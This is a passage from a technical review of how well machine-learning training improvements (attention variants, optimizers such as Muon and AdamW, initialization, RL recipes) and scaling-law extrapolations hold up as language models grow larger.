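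Zhao and colleagues kept all settings fixed to avoid tuning some methods better than others. Their experiment therefore tests only whether a method works when added to the baseline's recipe with no other changes. A developer preparing a large run would adjust the learning rate before giving up on a promising method. Giving every method, including the baseline, the same number of tuning attempts would be fair to all of them, but it would multiply the number of runs.

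Softpick offers better evidence about scale. Its inventors, Zuhri and colleagues, compared the published version with softmax at 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters, using about ten times as much compute per run at the larger size. At 340 million parameters, the training losses differed by only 0.004 and the task scores were about equal. Those results alone would have made Softpick look like a harmless replacement with useful side effects. At 1.8 billion parameters, however, Softpick's loss was 0.12 higher. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 43.5%, against 49.4% for softmax, and it also did worse on every other task.

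The team suggests two causes. In long texts, the many tokens with negative scores enlarge the denominator and so shrink the weight of the few that matter. Many attention heads also stop producing any output. At the end of training, this affected 21% of heads in the larger model and 9% in the smaller. The share was still falling, so longer training might narrow the gap. The team trained only one model of each kind per size and reused softmax's settings, so the cause remains in doubt, but a difference of 0.12 is far too large to be ordinary variation between seeds. The simplified version, also known as "Softpick", succeeded at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, so the two results would seem contradictory to a reader who knows the methods only by that name.

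### A small difference in loss, a large one in task scores

The worst failure in the re-test was barely visible in the loss. Zhao and colleagues measured a loss of 2.547 for sigmoid attention, about 2% above the baseline's 2.489, but its average score was 16 points lower. SSMax and AttnRes each scored only 6 points below the baseline, though their losses were 3% and 13% above it.

A developer who looked only at loss would have rejected both sigmoid attention and SSMax, although the team argues that a ranking by loss would have missed their failures. On a scaling curve with an exponent of 0.05, a loss 2.4% higher is equivalent to throwing away almost 40% of the compute. But the loss did not show the extent of the damage. Sigmoid attention scored 32% on the twelve tasks, where random guessing would score roughly 31%.

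Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of attention that some tasks need. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, it often has to find one particular earlier word. The baseline got 42% of these right and sigmoid attention almost none. This fits the cap of 1/n on each weight, which makes it hard for one token to stand out. But they also report that the other eleven tasks lost 3 to 8 points each. Even if each had lost 8 points, the average across all twelve tasks would have fallen by only 11, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

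A more mundane possible cause is the length of the text, n, which appears in the formulas for both sigmoid attention and SSMax. The models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the team measured the loss at that same length, but many test questions are much shorter. If the software used the actual length of each question, sigmoid attention would have divided by 100 instead of 1,024 on a 100-token question, making its output about ten times as strong as what the rest of the model was trained on. The formula for AttnRes, whose loss and score agree, does not contain n. Repeating the tests with n fixed at 1,024 would settle whether this conjecture is right.

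Either way, sigmoid attention does not always collapse. Ramapuram and colleagues report average task scores of 49.5 for their version and 49.4 for softmax at 1 billion parameters. With longer texts, the same design became slightly unstable and scored a point lower than softmax, and they had to add another normalization step. With that step in both models, sigmoid attention scored 59.6 and softmax 59.0 at 7 billion parameters. They had warned that dividing by n performs poorly unless the shift in the scores starts at the right value.

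Loss can be misleading even when the evaluation has no errors. Narang and colleagues tested transparent attention, which gives the second half of the model access to every layer of the first half. Its final loss was only 2% higher than the baseline's, but it scored 54.3 on language understanding, compared with the baseline's 71.7, and did far worse at summarization. It did slightly better than the baseline at translation.

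## Training methods measured at several model sizes

The re-tests of Transformer modifications compared at most two model sizes and used the same training settings for every method. Several teams have compared the same optimizers (the rules that turn errors into parameter updates) across a wider range of sizes, tuning each one separately. They disagree about whether the gains shrink in larger models, and much of the disagreement comes from how each team chose its settings.

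### How AdamW and the matrix-based optimizers work

After each batch of text, the software calculates a gradient, which gives for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The optimizer uses the gradient to decide how far to move each parameter. AdamW has been the usual choice for nearly a decade, according to Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. For each parameter w it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and applies this update:

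w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes steps about the same size for parameters with small gradients as for those with large ones. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter by a small fraction, η · λ, at each step.

Most parameters in a Transformer belong to large matrices. AdamW computes each parameter's update separately, while matrix-based optimizers such as Muon compute the update for a whole matrix together. For example, a hypothetical gradient with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) is the sum of a strong pattern, in which all four entries move together, and a pattern one-ninth as strong, in which the diagonal entries move one way and the other two move the opposite way. On its first step, AdamW divides each entry by its own size and gets (1, 1) and (1, 1), which contains only the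 strong pattern. Muon gives both patterns the same strength and gets (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model also learns from the weak one.

Muon approximates this result with repeated matrix multiplications. Shampoo and SOAP, two other matrix-based optimizers, keep running averages of how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by inverse powers of these averages. SOAP uses them to rotate the gradient so that its patterns separate into single entries, applies Adam's update to the rotated gradient, and rotates the result back. Khona, Vavre and colleagues note in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) that Shampoo without its running averages reduces to Muon.

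### A speedup that fell from 1.4× to 1.1×

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 520 million parameters, and tested a few of them at 1.2 billion. They trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, or one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio. They calculated an optimizer's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss, divided by the number the optimizer used. This is a compute-equivalent gain with model size held fixed, so any extra compute for the baseline can only go toward training on more tokens.

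They tuned in three phases:

1. In six settings with small models, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped.
2. In six more settings, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best value had shifted with model size or the amount of text.
3. For 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best values from a formula fitted to the 12 earlier settings. As a check they ran a full search for AdamW at 20 tokens per parameter, and the predicted values came within 0.003 of the best loss it found.

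No optimizer beat AdamW by more than 1.4×. The fastest were all matrix-based, with speedups of about 1.3× below 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion, the speedup was only about 1.1× and brought no benefit on downstream tasks, with Muon averaging 66.98 on ten tasks and AdamW 67.15. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. In the smaller models, though, the speedup of matrix-based optimizers grew with the amount of training text.

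Many of the optimizers were introduced with claims of a 2× speedup. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the gap between those claims and their own measurements to weak baselines. Several earlier papers had used the learning rate from GPT-3's published recipe, and tuning that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A fair comparison also requires tuning each optimizer separately, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. With shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage below 0.5 billion parameters.

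Comparing optimizers before training finishes can also rank them wrongly. Training recipes usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the rate falls. Some optimizers improve quickly at first and then level off, so unfinished runs make them look better than they are.

Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models to compare 11 optimizers at 124 to 720 million parameters. They also found that rankings depend on training length and that weight decay matters a lot. But their best methods at 720 million parameters were AdEMAMix and MARS, which refine AdamW and are not matrix-based, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size, the amount of text used for each update. The most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues used batches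 of roughly 20,000 and 100,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix average out noise. That explanation does not cover the 720-million-parameter models, which used batches of 1 million tokens. For those, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rates, which Semenov and colleagues carried over from smaller models and which were well below the best values Wen and colleagues found in their own searches.

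### A speedup that held at 1.4×

Carried-over settings, which can distort a comparison at 720 million parameters, might also explain the decline at 1.2 billion. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make that argument in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They used models of the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues, tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest, and used rules to adjust the settings for the larger ones. They set the learning rate using μP, a theory that chooses each layer's rate so that one update changes the layer's output by a similar amount at any width. They made the fraction that weight decay removes at each step proportional to 1/width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of about 1.4×.

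| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Tokens per batch | At least 0.4 million, tuned | 0.12 million, fixed |
| Muon's learning rate in the largest model | From a fitted formula | From μP |
| Muon's weight decay coefficient λ | Not retuned with size | Scaled so that η · λ falls as 1/width |
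| Muon's speedup, smallest to largest model | About 1.3–1.4× to 1.1× | About 1.4× throughout |

The speedups depended on how the team adjusted the learning rate and weight decay as the models grew. When the team left both unchanged, the speedups fell rapidly. When it applied the rule that suits AdamW to Muon, reducing both in proportion to 1/width, Muon's speedup fell below 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters.

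Wen and colleagues may have gone wrong by keeping Muon's weight decay, λ, the same as models got wider. AdamW's best learning rate, η, falls as 1/width, so η · λ also falls as 1/width, as it should, when λ is unchanged. For the hidden layers, Muon's best learning rate stays about the same at every width, so an unchanged λ leaves η · λ too high in wider models. If η · λ is right for the smallest model, with a width of 512, it is three times too high for the largest, with a width of 1,536. Wen and colleagues did retune Muon's learning rate, but lowering it enough to correct the weight decay would make the updates too small. They had concluded that Muon's weight decay didn't need retuning from a search on models of at most 520 million parameters, with a tolerance of 0.0064 in loss.

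Even a small effect can matter, because with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 1.2% difference in loss is enough to reduce a 1.4× speedup to 1.1×.

Doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay in Qiu and colleagues' larger models never improved the results for any optimizer, so the AdamW baseline was not badly tuned in those respects. But they kept the batch size fixed, and Wen and colleagues had found that AdamW's best batch size changes with scale. Qiu and colleagues regard their speedups as a lower bound because larger batches usually favour matrix-based optimizers. They measured the speedups only at 20 tokens per parameter and over a threefold range of widths, and they warn that μP may need correcting when width changes more than tenfold.

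### What would separate scale from tuning

Searching over learning rate and weight decay together, for both AdamW and Muon at every model size, would show why Muon worsens relative to AdamW as models grow. Scale would be the cause if this still happened with both optimizers at their best settings, and tuning would be the cause if it happened only with settings carried over from smaller models. Five learning rates and five weight decays for two optimizers make 50 runs per model size. At 1.2 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, each run needs about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as one of the 16-hour runs in the re-test of Transformer modifications, so the 50 runs would occupy one eight-chip machine for about a month. The results would settle the question at 1.2 billion parameters, but not at frontier scale.

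Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, did something similar on a single chip with tiny models, for a variant of Muon whose weight decay fades as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both versions, the variant had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52 over ordinary Muon. After a joint search for each version, the gain was 1.03. Xin then repeated the comparison at two larger sizes, with a less complete search:

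| Active parameters | Advantage with shared settings | Advantage after tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

(The advantages are differences in loss, in bits per byte of text. The full search at the smallest size gave 0.0026.) Someone who used only the shared settings would conclude that the variant's benefit shrinks with model size, but after tuning it grew. The shared settings were too high for both versions, though less so in larger models, and they hurt ordinary Muon more. The trend after tuning is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two larger sizes had one run per setting and some of the best values lay outside the range that Xin searched. Settings extrapolated from the two smaller sizes raised the loss at the largest size by 0.0014 to 0.0020, a sizeable part of the advantage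 Xin was trying to measure.

Some of the original benchmark's team now also treat weight decay as the problem. Because a Transformer normalizes its internal values, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant barely changes what the model computes. Weight decay controls how large the matrix becomes, and therefore how much each update changes its direction. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which fixes the size of both the matrix and the update. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and its lead grew with longer training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, its final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

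This shows that a larger gain is available at 1.2 billion parameters, but some of it may come from Hyperball rather than Muon, because Hyperball also helps Adam. In a public benchmark with a fixed small model, ordinary AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279, while Adam with Hyperball reached a slightly lower loss in 4,875 steps. Comparing Muon with Hyperball against Adam with Hyperball at each size would isolate Muon's contribution.

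Results on image models are mixed. *PAN 2* (2026) compared a hybrid of Muon and AdamW with AdamW alone, selecting the best batch size and learning rate separately at each model size. The hybrid's advantage in loss fell from 0.010 at 185 million parameters to 0.005 at 1.52 billion. This is evidence that the advantage really shrinks, although the search did not include weight decay, each result comes from a single run, and a smaller gap in loss need not mean a smaller compute-equivalent gain. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon's advantage per training step on another family of image models was stable from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters.

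Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA provide the largest language-model comparison here. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used for each token, on 3 trillion tokens. This took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, some 36 times the compute of the largest run in the original benchmark and a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW and scored 82.5 against 79.7 on mathematics, while the two were level on coding. The team matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's instead of tuning Muon's learning rate separately, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect. Developers have since used Muon in models with a trillion parameters. The prediction that Muon falls behind at 7 billion parameters therefore looks doubtful as a general rule, but these results don't show whether its speedup at such sizes is closer to 1.1× or 1.4×.

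Khona and colleagues also found a problem with SOAP that got worse with scale. To save time, the standard version recalculates its rotation only about every ten steps, and each recalculation leaves out the newest gradient. This caused early loss spikes that later died down at 621 million parameters, but it made training diverge at 8 billion. Recalculating the rotation at every step, with the newest gradient included, removed the problem.

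An optimizer that needs fewer tokens does not always train faster. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers by token count because good implementations of matrix-based optimizers add less than 10% overhead per step, but a 10% overhead would cancel a 1.1× speedup. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on small language models by wall-clock time because the Muon code took up more than half of the training time. The overhead also cancelled some or all of Muon's lead in the image models, which had 1.3 to 15 billion parameters.

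The choice of optimizer may also affect later training. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) than those trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. Most of the optimizer benchmarks measure only pretraining loss, so they would miss this reversal.

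### A vanished gain with a removable cause

In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reduced the random values from which training starts. The standard method draws each parameter from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. They used 1/d, which makes the starting values about 45 times smaller when d is 2,048. This lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. They traced the shrinking gain to parts of the architecture that researchers rarely change.

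They found two causes. The first is a safety constant in RMS normalization, which divides a layer's internal values by √(variance + ε), where ε is usually 10^-5. With standard initialization and a width of 2,048, the variance at the start is about 4.9 × 10^-4, so ε hardly matters. With small initialization, the variance is 2.4 × 10^-7, about 40 times smaller than ε, and the normalized values are only 15% of their intended size. At a width of 768 they would be 38%, so the constant shrinks them more in wider models. Reducing ε to 10^-12 lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.038 with small initialization and by 0.001 with standard initialization.

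The other cause is that attention heads put unneeded weight on the first token of a text, an effect that small initialization made stronger. Hang and colleagues added gates that let the model turn down the output of each attention head, which lowered the loss by a further 0.047 with small initialization and 0.004 without it. With both changes, the gain persisted up to the largest size they tested, and they estimate that it was equivalent to making the model 79% larger. The gain also faded in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the two changes restored it.

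In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, small initialization alone lowered the loss by 0.003. With standard initialization, the smaller ε and the gates together lowered it by 0.005. All three changes together lowered it by almost 0.09. A team that tested one change at a time at this size, as the controlled re-tests of Transformer modifications mostly did, would probably have rejected all three.

Other gains that vanish at scale may not be recoverable. Hang and colleagues had a specific hypothesis about what was suppressing the benefit, and they could test it because the prediction differed between the two kinds of initialization. A new obstacle could still appear above 1.5 billion parameters, but the safety constant should not become a problem again. With ε = 10^-12, the starting variance would not fall to ε until the model was about a million values wide.

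### Reinforcement learning methods that change places

After pretraining, developers improve models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one chip) to study how well methods for this stage work as compute increases. Most of their experiments use one 8-billion-parameter model, so they mainly test the effect of longer training, not larger models.

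They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. This score cannot rise above 100%, and they found that an S-shaped curve fitted it better than the power laws used for pretraining loss:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute used, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half of its total improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. A method can therefore be better by approaching its ceiling with less compute or by having a higher ceiling. If one method improves faster and another has the higher ceiling, which one scores higher depends on how much compute is used.

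The team compared training choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted values for three versions of ScaleRL show how a ranking can reverse. The percentages, calculated from the fitted curves, show how much of its own total improvement each version has reached.

| Version of ScaleRL | A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | At 5,000 GPU-hours | At 20,000 | At 100,000 |
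|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 79% | 98% | over 99% |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 18% | 75% | 98% |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 21% | 74% | 98% |

The standard version is far ahead at 5,000 GPU-hours, but both alternatives have overtaken it by 100,000. Three repeats of the standard recipe suggested an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling (A), so the 0.035 difference in ceilings is probably real but not large.

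The ranking of established methods also changed as the compute budget grew. GRPO (used in DeepSeek's recipe) and its descendant DAPO ignore a token in an update if its probability has already moved too far in the rewarded direction. CISPO, a newer method, keeps every token but limits how much each one counts. Replacing DAPO with CISPO in the team's early baseline raised the ceiling substantially. When the team compared complete recipes, some that looked better at small budgets ended up behind ScaleRL, which uses CISPO. The GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. Tuning also complicates the ranking, because changing DAPO's clipping threshold (how far a probability may move) changed its ceiling as well as its speed.

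As with small initialization, the value of a change depended on the rest of the recipe. Calculating the model's final outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the early baseline. Removing the higher precision from the finished ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. A team that tested only the finished recipe on the smaller model could have dropped the higher precision as unnecessary.

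The fitted curves also predicted longer runs well. The team forecast a ceiling of 0.645 from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the score followed the curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. These forecasts extend a run already under way on the same model by a factor of two or three, and do not predict how a method will behave on a larger model. Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO, a rival of CISPO, behaved differently on models of different sizes. It performed almost as well as CISPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, and although its training sometimes collapsed, restarting from an earlier point rescued the run. Repeated restarts did not rescue training on the larger Scout model.

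## How well small runs predict large ones

Developers rarely test an idea at frontier scale before they commit to it. They train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the losses and extend it to the target size. The predictions can be good over a ten- or hundredfold increase in compute, but most published experiments use a millionth of frontier compute or less. In an extrapolation that large, small errors and assumptions that seem harmless can determine which of two designs appears better.

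### Fitting a curve and extending it

The most widely used curve comes from the Chinchilla project:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited text. A team comparing a new design with a baseline proceeds roughly like this:

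1. Choose several compute budgets. At each one, train models of different sizes, with less text for the larger ones so that they all use the same compute.
2. Tune the learning rate and batch size for each model.
3. Fit the constants E, A, B, a and b to the best losses.
4. Use the curve to find the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss at each budget. At the best split, the reducible loss falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is compute.
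5. Do the same for the other design, and compare the two curves at the compute of the planned run.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public standard of this kind, with five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The version that uses the least compute trains one model per budget with the baseline's best settings, and the version that uses the most tunes every model. A further test trains a model with 1 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens to check whether the gain lasts through longer training. For the two baseline architectures, the fitted curves missed the measured losses by 0.25% and 0.27% on average. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, an error of 0.25% in loss corresponds to about 5% in compute, so the method can detect fairly small gains within the fitted range.

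Beyond that range, the predicted loss depends heavily on the constant E. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists both the original constants for Chinchilla's data and a refit by Epoch AI meant to correct minor errors in the fitting. The table shows the loss each set predicts when parameters and tokens are in their best proportion.

| Compute (FLOP) | Original constants, E = 1.693 | Refitted constants, E = 1.817 |
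|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.553 | 2.553 |
| 10^22 | 2.114 | 2.141 |
| 5.88 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 1.917 | 1.974 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 1.772 | 1.864 |

Both columns describe the same kind of model. If they described two different designs, a test at 10^20 FLOP would show no difference between them. But at frontier scale, the left column's design would have a lower loss than the right column's could reach with any amount of compute, because the right column's loss could never fall below 1.817.

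The Chinchilla formula can also be wrong. It adds separate penalties for model size and amount of text, which assumes that more text helps a small model as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which they fit along with the other constants. When they predicted three runs at about 10^22 FLOP from smaller ones, the Chinchilla formula was off by 5.2% on average and theirs by 0.7%. Those errors correspond to factors of about 2.7 and 1.15 in compute. On a larger set of runs from another group, though, the two formulas predicted the most distant runs about equally well, with errors of 2.5% and 2.3%. At frontier compute, their estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter differ by a factor of a hundred.

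*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines a popular shortcut that fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, and traces the shortcut's extrapolation errors to poorly designed experiments. Some of these errors would cancel when comparing two designs if both designs' losses deviated from the formula in the same way.

### A rule from small models that misled large runs

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to conclude that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. The Chinchilla team, led by Hoffmann, found in 2022 that both should grow as C^0.5, or tenfold each for the same increase in compute. By then the Kaplan rule had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later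 models, which had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the Kaplan result and corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. It started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team obtained before adjusting it for batch size.

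| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into a prediction, understates the size of the largest models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. Kaplan's team also fixed warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its peak, at about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small models, that was more text than they should have seen in their whole training. The fixed batch size also left small models with only a few hundred updates. Hoffmann's team had suspected a different cause, a learning rate that did not decay in step with the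 length of the run, but correcting this moved the exponent by only 0.03.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to Kaplan's decision not to count embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, embeddings make up half the total. When they trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters, they got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, so the two explanations partly address different questions, but in both, the problem arises in the smallest models.

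All these distortions fade as models grow, so they change the slope of the fitted loss curve, and extrapolating to larger models magnifies the error. An error that raised every loss by the same percentage would shift the curve without changing its exponent. A badly tuned baseline also skews a comparison between two designs, and extrapolation magnifies that error too.

### An accurate law from tiny models

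Because of such problems, many researchers regard scaling laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters as unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the real problem is poor tuning. They trained models at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters, with random values for seven hyperparameters in each run. They did more than 800 runs at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of up to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on the larger ones.

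When only 4 settings were tried at each model size, no law relating loss to size was visible, because the losses depended more on luck in the choice of settings than on size. With 16 settings, the law was still too noisy to estimate. It was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256. The curve from the full search predicted the best loss at 268 million parameters with an error of about 0.0045 bits per character.

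Other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared prediction error by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. These results are compatible with the explanations of Kaplan's error, because a curve can predict loss well and still lead to a poor division of compute.

Small models need such long searches because far fewer hyperparameter settings work well for them than for larger models. The team also estimates that the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, falls towards one as models grow. If chance variation between runs is ignored, the gap between the best of M random attempts and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ). If 100 attempts get within a certain distance of the optimum when γ is 2, getting equally close takes about 14 attempts when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3. In the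 formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to one of their baselines, larger models are also less sensitive to a poor learning rate. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raises the loss by about 0.012 in a model with 100 million parameters at 10^18 FLOP, and by half that in one with 1 billion at 10^20.

The runs that need the most tuning also use the least compute. One run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

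Lourie and colleagues tried their method on the choice between Pre-Norm and Post-Norm, which had taken the field almost three years to settle. They trained 384 Pre-Norm and 1,151 Post-Norm models at three sizes, at about the cost of five runs with 1 billion parameters. Before comparing the curves, they checked four things:

- whether the search had come close to the best settings
- whether good settings became more common as models grew
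- whether models with equal loss did equally well on simple tasks
- whether a curve fitted to 4 million and 34 million parameters predicted the loss at 134 million

Pre-Norm passed easily. Post-Norm was harder to tune at every size, and its curve fitted less well. Pre-Norm also improved faster with size over the range tested, so the team recommends it, in line with current practice.

The extrapolation alone was less clear. It predicted that Pre-Norm would stay ahead if both designs had the same irreducible loss, but that Post-Norm would eventually overtake it at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own. Both versions fitted the data at 134 million parameters about equally well. The case shows that small experiments can support a correct conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that they would have settled an open question, because the team knew the accepted answer in advance.

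The team itself warns against picking the design with the lower extrapolated loss. When it fitted curves to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mostly because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied. The team's formula for how errors spread shows that prediction errors would still grow with distance even if the irreducible loss were known exactly. Suppose four model sizes are measured, each twice the last, and the reducible loss measured for the largest is off by 1%. The prediction for a model eight times larger is then off by 1.6%, and the prediction for one 65,000 times larger is off by about 5.5%.

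A step of that size would go from 34 million parameters to about 2 trillion. The team tested a step from 34 million to 268 million, a 64-fold increase in compute. The largest models in the test used about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP each, roughly a thirty-millionth of the estimated compute for Grok 4.

### Carrying settings to a larger model

A developer who has chosen a design on small models still needs settings for the large one, and cannot train it hundreds of times to find them. Hyperparameter transfer uses rules to carry settings tuned on a small model over to a larger one. The best-known rules are those of maximal update parametrization (μP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021.

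Each unit in a hidden layer adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. One AdamW update moves every weight by about the learning rate η, and these moves tend to reinforce one another, so the sum changes by roughly η · d. Doubling the width doubles the effect of the same learning rate. To correct for this, μP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width, and it has separate rules for the first and last layers and for the starting values of the weights. The best setting for a narrow model should then be close to the best one for a wide model.

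The theory concerns width and, strictly speaking, describes the limit of very wide networks. The basic version does not cover how to adjust the settings for a deeper model, a longer run or a different batch size, all of which also matter. In the fits by Wang and colleagues, training the same model on ten times as much text lowers the best learning rate by about 30% and triples the best batch size. The rules also depend on the optimizer, and applying AdamW's rule to Muon by itself eliminated most of Muon's speedup in larger models.

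*ArchSpace* takes another approach, fitting curves to the best settings for smaller models and using them to predict the best settings for a larger one. At 1 billion parameters, the predicted settings still differed from the best ones the team could find, so the team searched again, starting from the predictions. Lourie and colleagues suggest that many transfer methods work reasonably well because large models tolerate imperfect settings.

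Neither approach guarantees that an improvement will survive. Good transfer rules remove one reason for a gain to disappear, but the gain can still shrink at larger scale even when both designs use their best settings.

### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Even a correct forecast of a model's loss doesn't show what the model can do. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence on this question. It compares more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models during training) of Transformers and of Mamba, an architecture without attention. Models trained on the same data to the same training loss had similar losses on tasks such as science questions and everyday reasoning. Architecture made little difference, and model size, text length and optimizer settings made almost none.

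A Llama model trained on The Pile, a mixed collection of text, had a lower average loss on held-out text than one trained on educational web pages (3.41 against 3.58), but a much higher loss on the tasks (4.68 against 4.04). Improvements to the data therefore need to be tested directly on tasks, even if changes to the architecture may not.

The similarity is only approximate. Mamba and Llama models trained on the educational pages had the same loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that source, but on easy science questions Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. The team measured the loss on the correct answer rather than how often the models chose it. That loss can fall steadily while accuracy stays at the level of guessing, as happened with Mamba on harder science questions.

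Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that scores on only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study (39%) improved smoothly as loss fell, the pattern a simple formula assumes. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much or jumped suddenly. The pattern for a single task could also change with the set-up. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices. A reading test appeared to show no trend in one study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

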